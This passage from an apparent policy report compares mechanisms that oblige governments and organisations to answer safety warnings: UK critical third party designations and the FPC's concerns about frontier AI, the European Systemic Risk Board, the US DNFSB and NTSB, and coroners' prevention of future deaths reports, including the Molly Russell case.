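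| November 2026 | Treasury designates five more | 64 |

The 2023 Act lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA can then gather information from the supplier, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. The supplier must manage risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident.

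Most of the delay came after Parliament had acted. Ministers took less than two years to turn the FPC's warning into an Act, but regulators and the Treasury took another three to apply it to any company. Some of that time went on consultation and detailed rules, which is hard to avoid when regulators start supervising an unfamiliar industry. The eighteen months between the rules taking effect and the first designations are harder to justify. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes a procedure that usually begins with a regulator's recommendation. The company then has three months to make representations, and the Treasury has up to three more to decide. If the regulators and the Treasury had started this procedure when the rules took effect, they could have finished it by the middle of 2025.

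In October 2025, the rules were in force but no company was subject to them. That month, a major cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Designating the supplier earlier might not have prevented the outage, but it would have given regulators a legal right to information from the supplier and required the supplier to keep them informed.

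The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, was investigating AI in financial services at the time. Lucy Rigby, then the minister responsible for the sector, told the committee on 4 November that she expected the first designation within a year, according to Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties' under FSMA 2023* (2025).

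In their January 2026 report, the MPs criticised the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA for a wait-and-see approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. They objected that the government had still not designated any companies a year after the rules took effect, and urged it to designate the AI and cloud providers that finance depended on. They also wanted the regulators to run AI-specific stress tests, and the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how its consumer protection rules applied to AI.

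Six months later the Treasury made its first designations. The government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, names Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK, effective 13 July 2026. Rigby had promised a designation before the MPs reported, so their criticism probably did not start the process, though it may have made further delay more embarrassing.

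On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These companies supply financial firms with specialised services, such as BlackRock's investment management platform, Aladdin. The law doesn't limit the length of the list, but the government expects it to stay short.

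A week after the second round of designations, the regulators asked for views on how to recover the cost of overseeing these companies, with responses due by 19 January 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). A notification that includes a request for a new remit should probably also include a proposal for funding it.

Five years between a warning and the start of oversight would be far too long for frontier AI, though it may have been tolerable for cloud computing, where dependence grew gradually and the worst outcome people expected was a long outage. In June 2026 the FPC found that progress in AI since its December 2025 report, about six months earlier, had significantly increased the risks to financial stability.

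### No AI developer is covered as such

None of the nine critical third parties is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models, and their cloud businesses also offer models from other developers, so some AI used in banking may run on services that the regulators now oversee. But the designations cover only particular legal entities and the systemic services they provide to finance. They give the Bank no authority over how Google trains its Gemini models or decides to release them.

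The Treasury could designate an AI developer under existing law if it showed that enough of the financial system relied on the developer's models that a failure could threaten stability or confidence. This may become easy to show as banks hand more of their work to AI agents.

Designation would still deal with only one kind of danger. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that the regulators' oversight is limited to the resilience of the services a company provides to UK financial firms. The regulators could ask a developer what would happen to banks if its model went offline, but they would have much less reason to ask whether criminals could use the model to break into those banks, because such an attack need not disrupt the developer's service. A developer with no customers in UK finance would not meet the test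 for designation, even if its model helped attackers rob UK banks.

### What the FPC has said about frontier AI

In April 2025 the FPC published a paper on AI in the financial system. It covered banks' and insurers' use of AI in important decisions, AI-driven trading, dependence on a few AI suppliers, and the use of AI in cyberattacks. In her letter that November, Reeves asked the committee to keep considering the risks to financial stability from widespread adoption of AI, alongside the economic opportunities.

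By the following summer the committee was more worried. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), AI created two quite different sets of risks.

Some of the risks were familiar financial ones. Investors had pushed up the share prices of a narrow group of AI companies, hedge funds had borrowed more to invest in shares, and AI companies were borrowing at an unprecedented pace. If expectations about AI's profits changed, share prices could fall sharply and lenders could lose money. The ordinary methods of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) suit these risks. It can run stress tests, monitor how much investors borrow and make sure banks hold enough capital.

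The other risks came from frontier models' growing ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and to carry out attacks that took several stages. Defenders could use the models too, but attackers might exploit a weakness before a bank had time to fix it. Banks and their suppliers would also have to patch software faster and more often, and the FPC judged that the resulting errors and outages could become a source of systemic risk even in fairly benign scenarios.

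It expected the outcome to depend on how quickly capabilities improved, how far they spread to malicious actors, and how well firms adapted their defences. Financial regulators can influence firms' defences, but they have almost no say in how quickly developers improve their models or who gets access to them.

The FPC concentrated on what financial regulators could influence. It endorsed a joint statement on frontier models, issued by the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury in May 2026, which set out practical steps for firms to take within the existing framework for operational resilience. It welcomed an industry group's guidance on cyber resilience, supported a planned consultation on how banks manage technology risk, and called for closer cooperation between governments, regulators and suppliers. It also pressed for the critical third party regime to start operating, which happened less than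 three weeks later.

At that meeting, the FPC raised questions that could lead to a new law on AI, though it did not recommend one. It asked, for example, what level of resilience authorities should expect from smaller technology suppliers, and whether the financial sector needed shared infrastructure to recover from a severe attack.

The FPC had good reasons for its restraint. Banks could reduce their exposure immediately by improving their defences, whereas legislation would take years. The FPC would also have struggled to show that a specific law on AI developers would work and be worth its cost, as Reeves's letter required. And the Treasury, which would have received any recommendation, had just endorsed a statement that relied on the existing framework.

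Still, the FPC could have gone further. Section 9P lets it make recommendations to the Treasury on any matter within its functions, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes threats that originate outside finance. It could have told the Treasury that two of the main influences on a growing risk were beyond any British regulator's control, and left ministers to decide what to do. It could also have addressed AI developers directly, because the Act lets it make recommendations to anyone, although the developers would have had no duty to reply.

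The government continued to ask mainly for analysis. In the covering letter to HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), sent on 28 October, the new Chancellor, John Healey, gave AI more prominence than Reeves had. He said a deeper understanding of AI's risks was critical to adopting it safely, and thanked the FPC for its work on operational resilience and market stability. He did not ask in that letter whether regulators needed new powers over the companies that develop AI models.

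### How the EU grades the replies

In 2010, after the same crisis, the European Union set up a similar committee, the European Systemic Risk Board, with a stronger right to a response. The board brings together central banks, financial supervisors and the European Commission. It can issue warnings about systemic risks and recommendations that specify what the recipient should do and by when, but it cannot give orders. It can address recommendations to the EU as a whole, member states or supervisors, and to the Commission where EU legislation may need to change.

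The board decides case by case whether to publish a warning. A confidential warning is useful when publicity might cause a panic, for example by prompting investors to withdraw money from a weak market. Publication puts more pressure on the recipient and requires two-thirds of the votes. Before publishing, the board must tell the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Recipients may publish their views in response. In September 2022 the board publicly warned of severe risks across the EU financial system.

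The recipient of a recommendation must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. The board's staff and members then assess the reply against criteria set in advance. A recipient that has acted receives one of five grades, from fully compliant to non-compliant. If it has not acted, the assessors decide whether its explanation is sufficient. When the board finds a response inadequate, it tells the recipient and the Council in confidence. If the recommendation was public, the European Parliament can invite the board's chair to discuss the decision.

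Recipients don't have to reply to a warning from the board, but the board can follow it with a recommendation, which they must answer. In November 2016 it warned eight countries, including the UK, about risks from their housing markets. In 2019 it found that six of them, including Sweden and the Netherlands, had not done enough, and sent them recommendations. If the Treasury ignores a request from the UK's FPC, the committee has no equivalent next step and can only repeat the request or complain in public.

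Many of the institutions the board grades are also its members, so they may be lenient with each other. A good grade shows that a government did what the board recommended, which will not reduce the risk much if the recommendation was weak. The board also cannot penalise a government for a bad grade. Even so, an official who wants to do nothing has to give a written reason, and somebody outside the official's ministry has to decide whether it is good enough. The Treasury faces neither requirement when it receives a recommendation from the FPC.

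## US safety boards that the government must answer

Two American safety boards have a right to a reply from the government, which the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) lacks. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the Energy Secretary on safety at the sites where the United States makes and maintains nuclear weapons. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, road vehicles and pipelines. Neither can make safety rules. But when the DNFSB sends a recommendation to the Energy Secretary, or the NTSB sends one to the Transportation Secretary, federal law requires the Secretary to reply in writing within a fixed number of days and to explain any refusal.

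### How a nuclear safety recommendation proceeds

During the Cold War, the government shielded nuclear weapons production from independent oversight, and workers, nearby communities and the environment suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). Congress established the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, after revelations of reckless operations at the sites. It left the Energy Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the facilities, according to the U.S. Code's *Mission and functions of Board*. This makes it convenient for the Board to send its recommendations to the Secretary, who can both change the rules and tell the plants what to do, but it also means that the Secretary judges criticism of his or her own department.

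The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) requires the DNFSB to send the Secretary a draft, with its findings and supporting data, at least 30 days before issuing a recommendation. The Secretary has 30 days to comment, and the DNFSB can allow more. The department can use this stage to correct mistakes or to argue for a weaker recommendation before the public sees it.

Once the Secretary has the final recommendation, the DNFSB must promptly publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and invite public comments for 30 days. The Secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and to describe what the department will do. The DNFSB can extend this deadline by up to 45 days. The Secretary must also publish the response, and the public has another 30 days to comment on it.

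A Secretary who wants to refuse a recommendation must do so twice. If the Secretary rejects any part of it, the DNFSB must either reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasoning and report it to the committees of Congress that oversee defence and energy and those that control the department's budget.

For anything the Secretary accepts, the department must produce an implementation plan within 90 days of publishing the final decision. It can take another 45 days if the Secretary explains the delay to the DNFSB and the committees. It then has a year to carry out the plan. If the work takes longer, the Secretary must tell the committees why and when it will finish. If the Secretary decides the work is impracticable for budget reasons, or would prevent the department from meeting its annual requirements for the weapons stockpile,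 the Secretary must report this to the President as well.

Even when the Secretary accepts a recommendation immediately and nobody needs an extension, this timetable allows almost a year and a half between the draft and the end of the work. If a threat to public health and safety is imminent or severe, the statute requires the DNFSB to skip the draft and send its recommendation to the Energy Secretary and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Defense Secretary. The President then decides whether to accept it, with advice from the Energy Secretary, who runs the facility. The DNFSB must promptly publish the recommendation and send it to the committees, and the President must promptly give them the decision and the reasons. The statute sets no deadline in days for any of these steps.

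The publication rules do not apply to classified information. The DNFSB must also report to Congress every year on unresolved safety problems, and every six months on any written requests for information that the Secretary has denied.

### Recommendation 2020-1

In August 2018 the Department of Energy proposed changes to its main nuclear safety regulation. Under one change, officials would no longer have to approve the annual update of each facility's safety analysis, in which a contractor identifies hazards and the controls that contain them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) thought the changes would erode the department's safety rules. In February 2020 it issued the eleven-part Recommendation 2020-1, which asked the department, among other things, to plan for ageing infrastructure and to keep annual approval while investigating why contractors and officials struggled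 with the annual schedule.

Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette obtained an extension and replied on 11 June 2020, the last day the law allowed. In his letter, published in the Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2020), he rejected eight parts of the recommendation and partly accepted three. He rejected five because the department was already considering those subjects in its rulemaking, and three because the subjects fell outside that rulemaking, two grounds that together could justify rejecting almost any proposal.

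Brouillette also argued that annual approval effectively made contractors submit the same changes twice, because they already needed approval for any change that took a facility outside its approved safety limits.

Four months later the department adopted the new regulation and dropped annual approval. The recommendations statute does not require a Secretary to wait while the DNFSB decides whether to reaffirm a recommendation. When the DNFSB reaffirmed this one in June 2021, the rule it had objected to was already in force, and it had to revise several parts of the recommendation.

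Jennifer Granholm, the next Energy Secretary, accepted all thirteen parts of the revised version that September. But in her final decision (Department of Energy, 2021), she maintained that the existing rules already gave adequate protection. For the three parts that involved changing the regulation itself, she added that the department "cannot commit to a specific outcome in a future rulemaking", because doing so would be inconsistent with the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules. She also agreed to an independent review of how contractors prepared their annual safety documents, but did not agree that there was a safety problem.

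Her legal point applies to any notification that asks for new regulation. If the law requires a government to consult before making a rule, a minister who accepts the request can promise to begin the process but not to adopt the rule.

*Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements*, the Department of Energy's official chronology, shows how closely the board and the department kept to the timetable.

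| Step | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary accepts or rejects | 45 days, plus up to 45 more | 90 days |
| DNFSB reaffirms or revises | No limit | 355 days |
| Secretary makes a final decision | 30 days | 99 days |
| Department sends an implementation plan | 90 days, plus up to 45 more | 220 days |
| Department completes the plan | One year, or an explanation to Congress | Unfinished after four years |

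The DNFSB itself caused the longest delay before the implementation stage. Congress had set deadlines for the Secretary but not for the board, perhaps because it expected a safety body to act quickly.

A month after the deadline for its final decision had passed, the department told the DNFSB that it needed more time, although the law allows no extension at that point. It then took ten weeks to publish the decision. The 90 days for the implementation plan run from publication, so the delay also gave the department ten more weeks to prepare the plan. The law sets no penalty for missing any of these deadlines.

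The department carried out some of the plan. Between December 2022 and June 2024 it sent the DNFSB an analysis of possible changes to the regulation, a comparison of ways to manage ageing infrastructure, and the independent review that Granholm had promised. But some of the promised work was still unfinished in July 2026, more than six years after the recommendation.

In 2019 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) recommended better protection for workers near facilities in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy rejected the recommendation, saying in its final decision that actions already complete or under way met the concerns (Department of Energy, 2020). The DNFSB later required the department to report every year on its safety improvements. The report due in April 2026 did not arrive on time.

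### A board with one member

The DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016) provides for five members and sets a quorum of three. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired and left two members. Thomas Summers finished his term that October. Patricia Lee has been the only member since then, and her term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

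The President nominates members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), and the Senate confirms them. The board's inspector general wrote that the Senate had received no formal nominations and that the board had not had full membership since before the Covid-19 pandemic (DNFSB OIG, 2025). In a notice for a briefing on 12 November 2026, the Arms Control Association said the White House had still not nominated enough people.

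The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot issue formal recommendations without a quorum, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaigners' alert. The Energy Secretary is still legally required to respond to recommendations, but an administration can avoid receiving any by leaving board seats empty, without asking Congress to repeal the requirement.

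Lee and the staff can still investigate, write letters and require reports. In October 2025 they sent the department the results of an investigation at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. Workers had made allegations about quality checks on safety components, and the investigators found nineteen opportunities for improvement. The department missed the April 2026 deadline to respond.

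Some officials blamed such silences on the board's lack of a quorum. In a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that month (DNFSB, 2026), Lee replied that the department's duty to cooperate did not depend on how many members the board had. She also objected to a 10 March memorandum in which senior officials claimed that the Secretary could refuse access to anything the department considered outside the board's jurisdiction. The law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. Congress strengthened that wording in 2019, the year after the department took a similar position.

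Lee asked for a reply by 30 May and did not get one. In July she reported to Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, and that the board's access problems were the worst in its history (DNFSB, 2026). Officials had defended some refusals by saying that documents were for internal use or that meetings mostly concerned non-nuclear buildings. The department had also met none of its outstanding commitments under implementation plans.

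The dispute has already prevented the board's staff from completing a safety review. They wanted to examine the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, since a stray current could be very dangerous, and asked for 33 documents. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons programme, met the staff twice, then suspended its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction.

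The board also stopped publishing its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it worked with the department on reviewing them for sensitive material, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada nuclear site in late November. All this has happened while the department increases weapons production and rewrites its safety standards, which is when independent advice would be most useful.

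### The Transportation Secretary's 90 days

The NTSB has a simpler procedure. Under the U.S. Code, the Transportation Secretary must respond formally in writing to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days, stating whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of it. The response must include a proposed timetable for anything the department will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB must publish every recommendation and response in a free online database.

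The Secretary also reports to Congress each year on recommendations about airlines. The report must cover recommendations that the department has refused or has accepted but not completed, with an explanation for any missed deadline. In 2024 Congress abolished another annual report, on the status of regulations.

The statute gives the NTSB no second round like the DNFSB's, but the board can apply pressure by classifying every recommendation according to what the recipient has done. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* explains that a new recommendation is "Open—Await Response" until a reply contains enough information to assess. The NTSB can then mark an open recommendation as having an unacceptable response, and it eventually closes each one as acceptable or unacceptable. The department therefore cannot declare a recommendation complete just because it has taken some action.

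The NTSB closes a recommendation as acceptable if the recipient does what the board asked, does more, or solves the problem another way. Between 1967 and the end of 2025 it closed more than 13,000 recommendations, 82% of them as acceptable, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. In 2025 it closed 113 as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptable rate of 90%. The rate for aviation recommendations was lower that year, with 17 acceptable and 8 unacceptable.

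These rates leave out recommendations that are still open. The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations in total, so the share that recipients have carried out is probably closer to two-thirds. That estimate is rough because the board counts a recommendation once when it issues it, but may count it once for each recipient when it closes it.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport, across the Potomac River from Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

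Evidence of the danger had existed for years. In records from October 2021 to December 2024, NTSB investigators counted 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and a commercial plane came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control within the Transportation Department, had access to such data before the crash. But no one has to respond to near misses recorded in a database, and the Secretary's 90 days to respond begin only when the NTSB sends a recommendation.

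The NTSB issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA on 7 March, 37 days after the collision. It had found too little separation between helicopters on one stretch of a route along the river and planes using one of the airport's runways. It asked the FAA to keep helicopters off that stretch while planes were using the runway, and to find them another route. The Transportation Secretary acted immediately, according to the NTSB, and the FAA closed that stretch the same month.

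The FAA acted quickly because the accident had killed 67 people close to the capital, the remedy was inexpensive, and the agency could adopt it without new legislation or a long rulemaking. The law had little to do with the speed, since the statute allows 90 days to answer any recommendation, although the NTSB asks for answers to urgent ones within 30.

Progress was slower on the broader recommendations. The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 with 75 findings and 50 recommendations. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps that had contributed to the collision (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). She credited Congress with historic steps but noted that it had left for its August recess without acting on a final bill. The Transportation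 Secretary's duty to reply does not apply to Congress or to the Army, whose helicopter was involved.

### Whether a duty to reply leads to action

The NTSB's 82% is the most encouraging figure in this field, but it does not show how much a duty to respond contributes. The board has addressed recommendations to more than 2,470 recipients, including manufacturers, railways, trade associations and local authorities, and the Transportation Secretary's statutory duty covers very few of them. After a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the county's emergency management agency rewrote its response plan as the NTSB had recommended, though that duty did not apply to it. A fair test would compare recipients who must reply with similar ones who need not, but the 82% combines both groups.

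The NTSB also recorded 356 improvements in 2025 that were made without a formal recommendation, almost three times the number of recommendations it issued. Boston's transit authority, for example, began installing cameras on all its streetcars after investigators said they could not tell why a driver had sped through a red signal. A legal deadline may matter less than the NTSB's technical reputation, public attention after an accident and the fear of being blamed for the next one.

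The DNFSB's experience shows that acceptance can mean little. Between 2020 and 2021 the department went from rejecting most of Recommendation 2020-1 to accepting all of it, but its opinion of its own rules did not change. A government that publishes only its acceptance rate would count this as a complete success. A better measure would be the number of promised actions finished on time, preferably with an outside body deciding what counts as finished, as the NTSB does.

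The duty was still useful because it required Brouillette to put weak reasons in writing and Granholm to say what she would do, and it lets anyone calculate how late the department was. Nobody can calculate that for the British government's review of gaps in AI regulation because it never had a due date. But both American boards depend on Congress to act on such evidence. When the Energy Department stopped replying in 2026, Lee could only write to Congress about it.

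### Why neither board makes rules

The case against giving the boards the power to issue orders starts with the NTSB's history. Congress created the NTSB inside the Transportation Department in 1967 and moved it out in 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The department's own rules and operations affect safety, so an accident may be partly its fault.

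A safety board that also regulated the industry would have a conflict of interest when it investigated accidents. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off because four bolts were missing. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight of its factory staff, and found that the Federal Aviation Administration's ineffective inspection and audit planning had contributed. If the investigators had planned those audits themselves, they would have had a reason to look less closely at them. An AI safety board that also licensed models would have the same conflict if a model it had approved caused harm.

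An advisory board can also be more direct than a regulator because it doesn't have to defend a rule in court or negotiate the details with industry. It can recommend what it thinks safety requires and leave the Secretary to weigh the cost. Companies may be more candid with investigators who cannot fine them, though this advantage shrinks if a regulator can use what they disclose.

A board with this kind of independence has to accept that its recommendations may be refused. Lacking rule-making power does not by itself make a board independent. The DNFSB has never been able to give the Energy Department orders, but the department has still restricted what the board's staff can see. At the end of 2025, the NTSB had four of its five members and could keep issuing recommendations, while the DNFSB had one member.

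## Coroners' reports on preventable deaths in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales are independent judges who investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. A coroner who discovers a continuing danger to life must warn somebody who can act on it. Because each coroner works in a particular area and any of them can issue a warning, a government would struggle to silence them by leaving posts empty, as it can with a single safety board. Coroners issued 654 of these warnings in 2025, 8% fewer than the year before, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025*. Most go to hospitals, councils and other local bodies, but a coroner can also write to a minister, who then has a legal duty to reply.

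### The duty to report and the duty to reply

Under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, a coroner must make a *prevention of future deaths report* if an investigation reveals something that raises a concern about a risk of other deaths, now or later, and the coroner believes somebody should act to remove or reduce that risk. The coroner sends the report to a person or organisation that may have the power to act. Before 2013, coroners could choose whether to report.

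The Chief Coroner's guidance to coroners, *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), describes the first condition for making a report as a "relatively low threshold". The danger reported need not have contributed to the death under investigation. After the Grenfell Tower fire in London, for example, the coroner's report raised concerns about the mental health of survivors.

The second condition leaves more to personal judgement, and two coroners can reasonably reach opposite opinions on the same facts. Coroners may also consider whether the recipient is likely to act, including whether it has the money. This weakens the duty, because a coroner who expects a department to say it lacks the money can decide not to write to it.

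Coroners can report a danger without showing that existing regulation fails to cover it, so they don't need to know every regulator's powers. The Chief Coroner tells them to identify the concern and let the recipient decide what to do about it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, by contrast, has to propose a remedy to the Treasury and justify its cost.

A coroner usually reports after the inquest (the court hearing into the death), and the Chief Coroner expects the report within ten working days. Coroners can report earlier if the danger is urgent. Otherwise the warning may come long after the death, since the average inquest took about 31 weeks to complete in 2025.

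The recipient then has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows longer. Part 7 of the Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013, *Action to prevent other deaths*, requires the reply either to describe the action taken or proposed, with a timetable, or to explain why the recipient proposes none. This duty applies equally to cabinet ministers and care homes. A recipient who thinks the coroner has made a mistake can say so in the reply, but the coroner cannot withdraw the report.

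Both documents are published by default. The Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* explains that coroners send her the report and any replies together once the deadline for replying has passed, so the public may not see a warning until about two months after the recipient does. Journalists can ask the coroner for a copy sooner.

Before publishing a document, the Chief Coroner removes most personal details and anything that could help someone cause a death, such as the name of a novel poison or how to obtain it. If too little would remain for the document to make sense, she instead publishes a notice that it exists and says where to request a copy. Officials could treat a notification about a dangerous AI model the same way.

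### The report on Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north London, died in November 2017. The senior coroner for the area, Andrew Walker, recorded in his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". Social media platforms had used algorithms to select images, videos and text for her, including material about suicide and self-harm and material she had not requested. No British regulator was responsible for protecting children from such content across social media.

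Almost five years passed between Molly Russell's death and the end of the inquest in September 2022. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a charity named after her, blames part of the delay on Meta, the owner of Instagram. Her family had to request an adjournment because Meta had not followed the coroner's directions. The company disclosed more than 1,000 posts that she had engaged with, but only in the month before the final hearing.

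On 13 October 2022 Walker reported six concerns to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and to Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. The platforms did not separate children from adults, verify users' ages or match content to age. They used algorithms to supply content alongside advertising. Parents could not see or control what a child was viewing, or link the child's account to their own.

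Walker also recommended that the government consider creating an independent regulator and passing legislation to protect children. The Chief Coroner's current guidance does not allow coroners to make recommendations. But if Walker had only listed concerns, ministers would have been freer to answer each one with a voluntary code.

All five recipients replied, and the official page, Walker's *Molly Russell* (2022), publishes their letters. Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022) mostly described measures the company already had, such as private accounts by default for new users under 18 and stricter limits on the sensitive content it recommended to them. Meta said it did not offer separate platforms for adults and teenagers in the UK. It defended content-ranking algorithms as almost universal online and necessary given the volume of material.

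Twitter's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023) came in February, after Walker had granted an extension. Twitter also relied on existing safeguards, and argued that separating teenagers from adults could do harm because adults on a shared platform can support a struggling teenager.

Pinterest's *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022) committed the company to five actions by the end of 2023. Pinterest would limit the spread of depressive content to teenagers, remove more material about self-harm, and arrange for an outside service to test its moderation. It would also consult mental health experts and keep working on ways to establish users' ages.

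The Molly Rose Foundation's *MRF Comments On Social Media Responses To Prevention Of Future Deaths Report* called the companies' replies "underwhelming and unsurprising", though it gave Pinterest some credit for the independent testing. Walker had no power to check at the end of 2023 whether Pinterest had done what it promised.

### How much the Online Safety Act owed to the report

The Culture Secretary, Michelle Donelan (2022), replied on the last day allowed. She pointed mainly to the Online Safety Bill, which was already before Parliament and would make Ofcom the regulator that Walker wanted. The bill would require companies to assess how their algorithms exposed children to harmful content and to reduce the risk, and it would let Ofcom demand information about how the algorithms worked.

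Ministers had started work on online safety legislation long before the inquest ended. Carnegie UK's *Tackling Online Harm and the Online Safety Bill* (2024) dates the government's white paper on online harms to spring 2019. Written evidence to Parliament from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Home Office dates the draft bill to 12 May 2021. The government introduced the full Bill on 17 March 2022, almost seven months before Walker wrote his report. Less than two weeks after its introduction, Donelan's predecessor, Nadine Dorries (2022), cited the Bill in her reply to another coroner's report, about the deaths of four men.

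Walker's report therefore cannot have caused the central parts of the Act, which became law in 2023. It may have influenced some later additions. Donelan listed several changes the government had recently announced, including a new offence of promoting self-harm and a requirement for platforms to explain how they enforce their minimum ages. The largest companies would also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. These changes closely match Walker's concerns, but Donelan did not attribute any of them to him.

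The report also gave campaigners an official document to cite while the Bill was still going through Parliament. The Children's Coalition cited it in a letter that urged ministers to stop delaying and complained that each new government was trying to put its own imprint on the legislation. Molly died more than a year before the white paper, so her case could have affected policy well before a coroner reported on it.

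Donelan did not address Walker's request that the government review how companies retain material a child has viewed. Parliament has since passed powers over the disclosure and retention of information, which the Molly Rose Foundation described as recent in November 2025. These powers address the problem that had held up the inquest, so the report is perhaps more likely to have influenced them than to have influenced the creation of a regulator. They have not ended the problem. In autumn 2025 another coroner sent a report to Google after the company failed to respond to a request for information about the death of Leo Barber, aged 16.

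A minister can easily answer a coroner by pointing to a bill already in Parliament. The report would have tested the government more if nobody had been planning to legislate.

### How many recipients reply

The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a university project that collects coroners' reports, checked the published record and found no reply to 1,495 reports (28%) and only partial responses to another 741 (14%), according to Patient Safety Learning. Those percentages imply a total of about 5,300 reports.

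Studies of particular causes of death have found lower response rates. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* covers reports on 219 deaths, and fewer than half of the recipients had a published reply. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, a study of deaths involving drugs that prevent blood clots, found that National Health Service bodies had replied to 60 of 118 reports. Government bodies, including local authorities, had replied to 5 of 17, and only three of those replies were on time, though this sample is small. *The limits of PFD Reports*, a critique by the law firm Hill Dickinson, cites research in which 62% of reports on maternal deaths received no response.

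Official figures show far fewer missing replies. Coroners issued 713 reports in 2024, 25% more than in 2023, according to the Ministry of Justice. The Chief Coroner later found that only 16 of that year's reports were still missing one or more replies. Another law firm's analysis, Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), concludes from this that the system is broadly effective.

The two sets of figures measure different things. Researchers look for replies on the judiciary's website, so they count unpublished replies as missing. The Chief Coroner counts a reply even if it arrives months late. The opioid study also ends in 2022, before she began to name organisations that had not replied. Recipients may well have improved since then, but the 2% figure covers only replies that never came, so it does not show how many arrived within 56 days.

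### Naming those who stay silent

An organisation faces no penalty for failing to reply. The coroner cannot send a reminder, because the coroner's legal role ends when the report goes out. According to the Chief Coroner, a coroner can tell the bereaved family and the other recipients, in neutral terms, that an organisation has broken the law by not replying, and may copy the letter to the organisation. If a reply is vague or inadequate, the coroner can forward it to a regulator or anyone else who may find it useful. The Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, has defended these limits by saying that coroners are "judges, not regulators".

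Since the end of 2024 Durran has instead published the names of organisations that miss the deadline. The Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses*, published under the previous rules, had already included a similar list in 2013. The Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) contains four lists.

| Replies due | Reports listed |
|---|---|
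| January to mid-December 2024 | 25 |
| Mid-December 2024 to mid-June 2025 | 12 |
| Mid-June to mid-December 2025 | 9 |
| Mid-December 2025 to mid-June 2026 | 3 |

The first list covers almost a year and the others six months each, so the rate hardly changed at first and then fell sharply. Naming may have caused the fall. However, the lists include only cases that coroners' offices have confirmed, and busy offices may not confirm every case.

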